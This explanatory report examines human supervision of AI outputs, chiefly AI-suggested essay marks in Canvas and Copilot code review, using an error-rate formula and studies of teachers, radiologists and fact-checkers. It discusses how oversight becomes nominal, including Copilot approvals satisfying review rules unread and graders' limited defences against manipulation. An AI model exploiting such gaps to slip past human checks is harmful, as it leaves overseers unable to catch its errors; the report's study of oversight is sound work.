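# Meaningful human supervision of automated tasks in education and the workplace

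## What does it mean to supervise an automated task?

Human supervision of an automated task means that a machine does the work and a person answers for the outcome. The supervisor must accept, change or reject what the machine produces. This arrangement is older than artificial intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of research on it in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Schools and firms now also apply it to reading and judging, with language models drafting marks, feedback and computer code. In law and policy, the term for people supervising an AI system is human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk.

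### A teacher and a developer at work

In April 2026, Instructure made a tool that suggests marks for written work generally available in Canvas, its online platform for running school and university courses. Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* describes the steps. The teacher opens a student's essay and clicks Auto-Evaluate. The software compares the essay with the rubric, the list of criteria attached to the assignment, and fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion. The teacher can change any rating, edit any comment, or reset the evaluation. The teacher then clicks Submit Assessment to finish, and the student sees a note that the evaluation is AI-assisted.

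Instructure tells teachers that they must review and approve every score and comment before submitting them. It also says that the grading software does not verify factual claims, judge whether cited sources are credible, consider word count or citation style, or flag harmful content, and that it has only limited defences against attempts to manipulate the grading. An essay that cites a nonexistent book could therefore receive good ratings throughout. The teacher is responsible for all of these checks, but could click through the review and approval steps in a few seconds without reading the essay.

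The developer's case centers on the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that is submitted for review. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before the team adopts it. On GitHub, a service that hosts shared code, an assistant called Copilot, which runs on a choice of language models, can now write the change or review it.

When Copilot writes a change, it opens a pull request and requests a review from the developer who set the task. GitHub advises the developer to review the change thoroughly before merging (adopting) it. The developer can ask Copilot for revisions in a comment or edit the code directly. Where a project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count, and a second person must give one. Certain automated jobs, which may have access to secret credentials, also wait by default until somebody clicks to let them run.

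GitHub Copilot may review a code change before a person does. Its comments usually arrive in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's guide, and each is labelled high, medium or low in severity. Every Copilot review also assesses whether the change is ready to approve. By default this does not count as an approval, but administrators can now let it count towards the number the project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A change can then satisfy a one-approval rule before any person has read it. Even with this setting off, the human reviewer opens the pull request to find Copilot's list of problems and its verdict. A reviewer who agrees may approve without writing a comment, and the record of that approval does not show how long they spent on the code.

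### Why the errors are hard to see

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Whenever the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of many of its internal connections. Engineers don't write a rule for what makes a good argument, so a teacher who doubts a mark the model suggests has no rule to look up.

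The mistakes that remain tend to be fluent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess on a hard exam when they are unsure. It argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible but wrong statements. A wrong mark can therefore come with as well-phrased a comment as a correct one.

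A model can also answer one question correctly and then give an equally confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as an information problem, since users may know how good a model is on average but need to know how reliable it is on the task in front of them. He compares the model to a bridge whose pylons represent the model's knowledge. The spans between pylons alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which sags. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20 per cent of the way on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80 per cent of the way on the longer ones. Gans's analysis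 is theoretical and its numbers don't measure any actual system, but it offers a reason why a better model can still surprise its users, and why a supervisor can infer little from a good average score about how reliable the model will be on the next essay.

### Four arrangements

Both workflows require a person to approve every item. In principle, this means everything gets checked, but supervisors may not have the time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee a model that had marked two exercises with 41 answers each. The graders had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the model's, but all four groups in the study later called this goal unachievable. The workshops collected the graders' approaches and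 experiences, not a count of the wrong marks they found. Approving items one at a time also hides patterns that show only across many items. If a model marks one group of students slightly too harshly, each mark may still look defensible to a teacher who reviews the essays one by one.

The same graders eventually chose to check a sample. They favoured answers with zero or full marks and answers unlike the rest, because they expected the model to do worst on these. One group also wanted to look for students who had failed because the model gave them too few points. A sample chosen this way misses errors that nobody thought likely, such as a wrong but middling mark on an ordinary answer, and these could be numerous if the tool fails irregularly. A random sample would give a fair estimate of how often the model errs, but with either method, students outside the sample would keep their wrong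 marks.

Some systems settle most cases themselves and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, that answer stands. If it holds several, a person chooses. If a school sets the probability at 95 per cent, up to one set in twenty may lack the right mark. When such a set holds only one mark, the wrong mark stands and no teacher reviews it, because the system did not treat the case as doubtful. Software teams can use a cruder rule. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes can restrict it to certain file paths and leave the rest to people, who then don't see errors in the files that somebody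 judged safe.

A supervisor may also watch a process as it runs, with the power to stop it. The standard example is a worker who can press the stop button on a factory robot. A developer who follows a model through a long programming task is in much the same position, as is a teacher who monitors a class working with a chatbot. Watching works best for failures that are easy to notice. When a pupil accepts a wrong explanation, nothing alerts the teacher, and some failures finish before anyone can react. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents, systems that act on their own, make it harder for people to intervene in time.

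### Would the outcome differ without the person?

Supervision under any of these arrangements is meaningful when the person can detect, and does correct, errors that would otherwise stand. If the person signs off but the outcome would be the same without them, the supervision is nominal.

The test applies to a run of work, such as a whole pile of essays, rather than to a single item, because a teacher who leaves a correct suggested mark alone is right to change nothing for that essay. An override is a supervisor's decision to change or reject the machine's output. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes.

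Supervision can be meaningful, in that it catches errors, and still make the result worse. Suppose a model marks 100 essays and gets 10 wrong. A teacher who corrects 6 of the 10 has a catch rate of 60 per cent. If the same teacher also changes 9 of the 90 correct marks to wrong ones, the false override rate is 10 per cent, and 13 essays end up with a wrong mark, compared with 10 for the model alone.

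Ordinary records only partly show whether a supervisor catches errors. A log of overrides shows how often the supervisor changed something, but not which errors the supervisor let through, because nobody knows where those are. One remedy is to plant a known error in the work and see whether the supervisor finds it.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of a person for their oversight to work. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. From this they derive four requirements by conceptual argument. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, the person knows of both the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to.

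**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The teacher in Canvas has it because they can change any rating before submitting. They would lose it if the school released the suggested marks overnight and invited comments afterwards. A developer loses it when colleagues merge code on Copilot's approval alone and read objections later. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from real options that are merely unattractive. A developer who can delay a release only by going through an awkward meeting still has causal power.

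**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision, though not necessarily everything. The teacher has to know enough history to notice that an essay confuses two treaties, and enough about the software to know that it never checked the sources. A teacher who does not know this may take a high rating for "use of evidence" as a sign that the evidence is genuine. The developer often needs to know about more than the code on the screen. Someone new to a project can read a change carefully and still approve a fault because they do not know which other parts of the program depend on the code the model changed.

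A person can have the authority and knowledge to supervise a task and still fail because they lack **self-control**, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. This requires attention as well as will. Their example is a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. A teacher on the seventieth essay of the evening can recognize a bad argument and lower the mark, but may no longer be reading. The same goes for a developer who has spent the afternoon approving routine changes. In both cases, the way the employer designed the job may be at fault.

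**Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role, which for a supervisor means wanting to find the errors. A developer whose manager counts merged changes has a reason to want to merge them instead. Having to file a report after each override can also discourage a supervisor from finding errors, since, as Sterz and colleagues point out, a person who expects to have no good explanation may let a doubtful output stand. Even supervisors who mean well can look for different errors. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one grader concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about lowering them, because the students would otherwise have kept their points. Another grader in the same group thought that too many points do a student no harm and looked for marks that were too low.

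Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and that a responsible person also needs fitting intentions to be effective. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment built around a drone crash, is consistent with the claim about responsibility. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This finding is about perceptions, so it does not establish that those without a choice would have missed more errors, but it suggests that an employer who takes away a supervisor's power to act may also weaken their sense of knowing what is going on.

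All four requirements come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough in a given setting. A teacher who meets all four can still overlook a wrong mark. The list can therefore help explain why supervision has failed, but showing that supervision works requires looking at outcomes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. It can undermine epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and it is most likely when the system is usually right.

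### Oversight as a shared task

After a seminar in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, Gaube and colleagues defined human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a wrong mark, but was never given the role or trained for it, is not exercising it.

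The definition allows for three levels of ambition. In a handover, the person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Synergy also covers the risks of human intervention, as when the teacher in the invented example changed nine correct marks to incorrect ones. The counterfactual test needs this addition because a supervisor can make a difference for the worse.

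Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight covers how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight covers legal and contractual duties. One of their worked examples is software that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes the automatic transcript less accurate, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and this can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager who reviews one applicant at a time can disregard a score that rests on a bad transcript. But noticing that some groups' scores are drifting down requires a technician with figures for whole groups, and judging whether the pattern is unfair requires a compliance officer. A school could divide the work the same way, with someone other than the class teacher comparing suggested marks across classes.

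Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in the hiring case, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They warn that oversight with such flaws becomes symbolic and creates an illusion of control, and that the individual overseer may be blamed for a failure that began with the designers or the organisation.

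## How good must a supervisor be to improve the result?

The teacher in the earlier example, who corrects six wrong marks but spoils nine right ones, leaves the result worse than the model's own. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. How good the human must be depends largely on how often the model is wrong, which the human does not control.

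### Counting the errors

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the supervisor's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The supervisor misses a share 1 − *h* of the machine's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *h*). The supervisor also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the supervisor, the error rate would be *e*. The supervisor lowers it only if the errors removed, *eh*, exceed the errors added, (1 − *e*)*f*. This is the same as requiring:

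*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. If a model gets 19 marks right for every one it gets wrong, the teacher must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong mark as to change a right one.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 exam scripts and gets 50 of them (5 per cent) wrong. A teacher with a catch rate of 40 per cent corrects 20 of these and leaves 30. With a false override rate of 2 per cent, the same teacher also changes 19 of the 950 correct marks to wrong ones. Checking all 1,000 scripts therefore reduces the number of wrong marks from 50 to 49. The ratio of the teacher's catch rate to false override rate is 40 ÷ 2 = 20, just above the threshold of 19.

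Now the school switches to a better model that gets only 1 per cent wrong. The teacher corrects 4 of its 10 errors but spoils about 20 of the 990 correct marks, so about 26 scripts end up with a wrong mark instead of 10. The teacher is no worse than before, but the threshold has risen from 19 to 99 because there are far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct marks to spoil. A teacher with these rates helps only while the model gets more than about 4.8 per cent of scripts wrong.

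The calculation assumes that a teacher who spots a wrong mark replaces it with the right one. But a teacher might rightly distrust a mark of 11 out of 20 and change it to 13 when the essay deserved 15. If only 18 of the 20 corrections in the first example were right, 51 scripts would end up with a wrong mark, one more than without the teacher. The calculation also assumes that the teacher's rates stay the same when the model improves. But the remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower the catch rate, or the teacher may come to trust the model and change fewer correct marks. Finally, it assumes that all errors are equally serious.

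### When some errors cost more

A missed error can do more harm than an unnecessary change. If the costs differ, the condition becomes:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e* × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

For the better model and the same teacher, if a missed error is five times as harmful as a false override, the threshold falls from 99 to 19.8, and the teacher's ratio of 20 is just above that. Without the teacher, 10 errors at 5 units of harm each add up to 50. With the teacher, 6 missed errors add up to 30 and 19.8 false overrides to 19.8, for a total of 49.8. There are still about 26 wrong marks, but most are false overrides, which are less harmful.

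A school seems to have little reason to weigh marks this way. A wrong mark does a pupil the same harm whether the model or the teacher made the error, so weighting their errors equally is a sensible starting point unless the model's errors are larger. Code review is different because a developer who rejects a sound change usually causes a delay, while a fault that slips through may reach users.

A low threshold can make a supervisor look better than they are. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes written by a model contain a fault, and a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless revision. The threshold is then 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. A reviewer who objected at random would have a ratio of 1 and pass. A reviewer who sent back every change would also pass, because the 90 needless revisions would do 90 units of harm and the 10 faults would have done 200. If the revisions fix the faults, this reviewer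 improves the result without being able to tell good code from bad.

### Telling good from bad, or just objecting more

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, separates sensitivity from response bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in a machine's output. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, but note that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Until a school decides what counts as unfair marking, it can't tell whether a teacher who objects to a mark has caught an unfair one or raised a false alarm.

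In the usual picture, each script gives the teacher some degree of doubt about the suggested mark. Wrong marks cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, and some correct marks look suspicious. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the level of doubt at which the teacher changes the mark, and moving it changes the response bias. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

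*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the teacher in the example, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, which gives a *d′* of 1.8. The table compares this teacher with three other invented ones. Two have the same sensitivity but a different criterion, and the last can tell right marks from wrong ones more reliably.

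| Teacher | *d′* | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong marks left from 50 | Wrong marks left from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 40% | 2% | 49 | 26 |
| Quicker to object | 1.8 | 70% | 10% | 110 | 102 |
| Slower to object | 1.8 | 22% | 0.5% | 44 | 13 |
| More discerning | 2.9 | 80% | 2% | 29 | 22 |

A head teacher who looked only at catch rates would replace the original teacher with the one who is quicker to object, although that teacher more than doubles the number of wrong marks. The teacher who is slower to object catches the fewest errors of the four but does better overall than the original. None of the four teachers improves on the model that makes only 10 errors. To do so, even the more discerning teacher would have to object less often. If they spoiled only one correct mark in 1,000, they would catch about 42 per cent of the errors, and about 7 wrong marks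 would remain.

Telling supervisors to be more careful may therefore change only how often they object. Sensitivity depends partly on the material. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, ask whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and whether the person can notice them. A teacher who can't look up book titles has no good way to tell an invented one from a real one, and can only become more suspicious of them all.

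Supervisors can also become more suspicious without catching more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this with language models acting as supervisors. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps taken to reach them, in varying levels of detail. Together, the models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. But as the account became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent, while two of the others barely changed. The models always had the evidence that exposed each error. The study can't show how a teacher would react to a long justification, but it does show that the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge a supervisor.

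### Radiologists and an AI prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray alone or with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, estimated the probability that each condition was present without using the clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

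By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their assessments and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not significantly improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists' standard by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

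More evidence would not, on average, worsen the judgments of someone who combined it correctly. In the researchers' best-fitting model, the radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both rest on the same X-ray. Counting the same evidence twice can move a person's estimate too far, or even in the wrong direction.

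Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The best division of cases depends on the cost of errors. The radiologists' recommendations implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung), the calculation assumes that radiologist time costs $10 a patient. The AI should then decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

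The error formula gives a similar answer when applied separately to confident and uncertain cases. When the AI is confident and usually right, a supervisor has few errors to catch and many correct answers to spoil. The threshold for improving the result is lower when the AI is uncertain, and in those cases the radiologists did better than the AI.

Marking resembles the radiologists' task in several ways. It often has no definitive test either, so the standard may have to come from several experienced markers. The teacher and the model read the same essay, so the suggested mark is not an independent second opinion, even when the teacher agrees with it. Teachers may also have information the model lacks, such as what the class covered. But the radiologists saw a probability, whereas a marking tool may give a finished mark with a persuasive comment. The researchers say it is still unclear whether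 their conclusions hold for generative AI. The result applies less directly to code review, because a developer can often run a program and see whether it fails.

### Deciding which cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a method for dividing cases between people and an AI in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They show people cases with known answers, along with the AI's probability for each one. At each probability, they compare how often people are right with how often the AI would be. This requires a calibrated AI, meaning that 80 per cent of the statements it rates 80 per cent likely to be true are true. The AI decides alone where it does better than people, and people decide the rest.

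The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, but it doesn't need to explain why they make mistakes. The comparison could be misleading if the same probability produced different results when the wording changed or when the easy cases had gone to the AI.

In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. GPT-4o, a language model, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without internet access. The participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent if they had followed the AI on every statement.

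The overall figures combine very different cases. When the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, a clear improvement on the AI's estimate. When it gave a probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

At the upper crossover point, a probability of 69 per cent, the AI's answer is wrong 31 times in 100, and the participants did no better or worse than the AI alone. The formula then implies that they were about 2.2 times (69 ÷ 31) as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, whereas the teacher in the first example needed a ratio above 19.

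From the first-stage results, the researchers estimated how accurate different arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% |

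A second experiment tested the four arrangements that involve people and a simplified version in which the AI gave only one of three probabilities. Accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. As predicted, once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no detectable difference.

The researchers found that participants, unlike those in the radiology experiment, gave the AI's evidence roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, though this only slightly affected the quality of their information.

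A school could use the same method if it had trusted marks for a sample of scripts and a calibrated probability for each suggested mark. But the people in the experiment were not professional fact-checkers, and they saw the correct answer after every statement, whereas a teacher who approves a wrong mark may never find out. Each statement was also either true or false, so changing a wrong answer always made it right. Essays and pull requests are not so simple to judge, and a developer who spots a fault can still repair it badly.

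### What many experiments find together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

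The second comparison is an imperfect test of supervision because, if people alone were better than the machine, a combination could improve on the machine and still fall short of the people. The results are more informative when split by who was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a supervisor does.

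One experiment included in the analysis used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, still below the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. The AI's error rate was 27 per cent in both tasks, so the threshold for *h* / *f* was 2.7 in both, and people exceeded it only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

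In the fact-checking results, however, people were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the cases where it was uncertain. A supervisor who would mark a full set of scripts less accurately than the AI may therefore still be worth having for some of them. A supervisor who lowers average accuracy can also be justified when rare errors have very serious consequences, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

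The overall loss may have depended on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. But the loss reappears in an update limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone and so could be used for the second comparison. Without the outlying experiments, the loss falls to *g* = −0.20.

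AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The experiments vary so much that the average can't predict the result in a particular school or firm. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as something to test in further experiments because those studies may have differed in other ways too.

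The type of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it rested on only 34 results. Writing feedback or code with a model is a creative task, but accepting a suggested mark or approving a pull request is a choice between options, so the positive estimate does not apply to those decisions.

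## Do teachers correct wrong grades suggested by a machine?

Researchers can count how many wrong grades a teacher corrects only if they know which grades are wrong. This is easy to tell in simple addition but harder in essays, because trained graders who follow the same criteria often disagree.

### When is a mark wrong?

In Estonia's school-leaving essay exam, two experts mark each essay independently and the student receives the average. If the two scores differ by more than 30 per cent, a third expert reads the essay. In 2024, 8.5 per cent of 7,672 essays needed this third reading. Students appealed against 96 marks that year, and 60 per cent of the appeals led to a higher mark, although students who appeal probably have better grounds than most.

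*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and uses the disagreement between human markers as a standard for judging language models. The researchers took 1,545 essays from a trial run of a digital exam. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. For each essay, the researchers added up the lower of the two human scores on every criterion, then did the same with the higher scores. A model's total is within the human range if it lies between these two sums.

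This range can be wide. If one marker gives an essay 3 for argument and 1 for punctuation, and the other gives it 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6.

Even so, between 32 and 54 per cent of the models' totals fell outside the range in grade 9, depending on the model, and between 45 and 64 per cent in grade 12. GPT-4.1 did worst in grade 12, giving 4.7 points more than the human markers on average. Telling it not to be lenient only reduced this to 4.3. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers find the results encouraging for a first attempt in a small language. A third human marker would also fall outside the range of the first two on some essays, though the study doesn't measure how often. Some competent markers might therefore accept a mark outside the range.

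Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Depending on the model and the university, the model's mark fell in the same degree class as the official mark in only 34 to 62 per cent of cases, and was within three marks of it (out of 100) in 26 to 49 per cent.

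Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers took their human benchmark from earlier studies, in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 means the markers ranked the work in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The best model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, well within that range, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. A school therefore can't rely on a good result from elsewhere.

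On some tasks, human marks are an unreliable benchmark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.054 between human markers' rankings of short physics essays. A model could come close to the average human mark on such a task by giving every essay a middling score, even if it couldn't tell a good essay from a bad one.

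When judging a supervisor, it makes sense to call a suggested mark wrong only if it falls outside the range that competent markers would give under the agreed criteria. A teacher who changes a 62 to a 64 may not have corrected or introduced an error, since both marks could be within that range.

### Middling marks for strong and weak work

Corsi and colleagues found that the models did best on assignments with an official mark of 60 to 64, which the models marked 1.7 points too low on average. The models marked first-class work, which starts at 70, about 12 points too low, and work below 50 about 12 points too high. When two assignments were 10 points apart in the official marks, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart.

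Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an unusually high mark partly reflects the first marker's generosity. But the models' marks were also much less spread out than the universities' marks. Explicitly telling the models to counter this tendency improved none of them.

Getting a second mark from another model doesn't help much either. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19 per cent if the errors were independent. Running the same model again usually produced nearly the same mark. Even when all three models give an assignment a mark of about 63, it could still be first-class work.

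The average error also varies between settings, so a teacher can't correct the suggestions by adding a few marks to each one. The British assignments received marks that were slightly too low overall, whereas *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that an AI grader gave handwritten university exams 0.68 marks more than a human did.

### A suggested score of 5 out of 10

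In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) avoided disagreement over the right mark by making it obvious. They recruited 1,339 practising teachers in Greece through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answer elements were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the score came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

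The suggested score was always wrong, and whether it was too low or too high varied at random. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five elements were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

The main outcome was the grading fairness gap, the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the score at 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, while one who gave 7 to work that deserved 8 had a gap of 1.

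| Suggested score of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.386 | 1.586 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.942 | 1.818 |

When a score was too harsh, teachers left a larger error if they believed an AI had given the score. The two averages in the table differ by 0.2 points, or 14 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22 per cent, or 0.302 points, from a regression that controls for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points.

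When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. But the confidence interval, about −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treat lenient scores from the two sources alike. An analysis of both versions together did find that the label's effect depended on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

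The teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. After a harsh score from a colleague, the average remaining gap was 46 per cent of the original three points, compared with 53 per cent after the same score from an AI. For lenient scores, the gap was 65 per cent with a colleague and 61 per cent with an AI. The AI label therefore explains only a small part of what the teachers failed to correct. No group marked the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the rest was due to the suggestion. Some teachers may have thought that a pupil with one correct element out of five deserved more than 2.

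These averages measure how much error remained, not how many teachers corrected it. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the 5 alone and half corrected it fully, or that everyone moved halfway. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an August 2026 summary of the research, says that the AI label made teachers less likely to correct the grade, but the main outcome does not measure that likelihood.

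With harsh scores, the effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was close to zero for older teachers and those with only a first degree. The result for technologically confident teachers may be surprising, since they might be expected to be more critical of the technology. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

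As the British marks show, current models wrongly give middling scores to strong work. The Greek teachers corrected this kind of error less fully when the score was labelled as AI-generated. If teachers elsewhere behave the same way, the best students would lose most.

### Low opinions of the AI grader

After entering a mark, the teachers rated the original grader from −5 to +5 on intent, ability, responsibility, fairness and whether they understood its reasoning. They generally rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. In a closing survey, they were slightly unwilling on average to let AI grade, although 48 per cent used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026).

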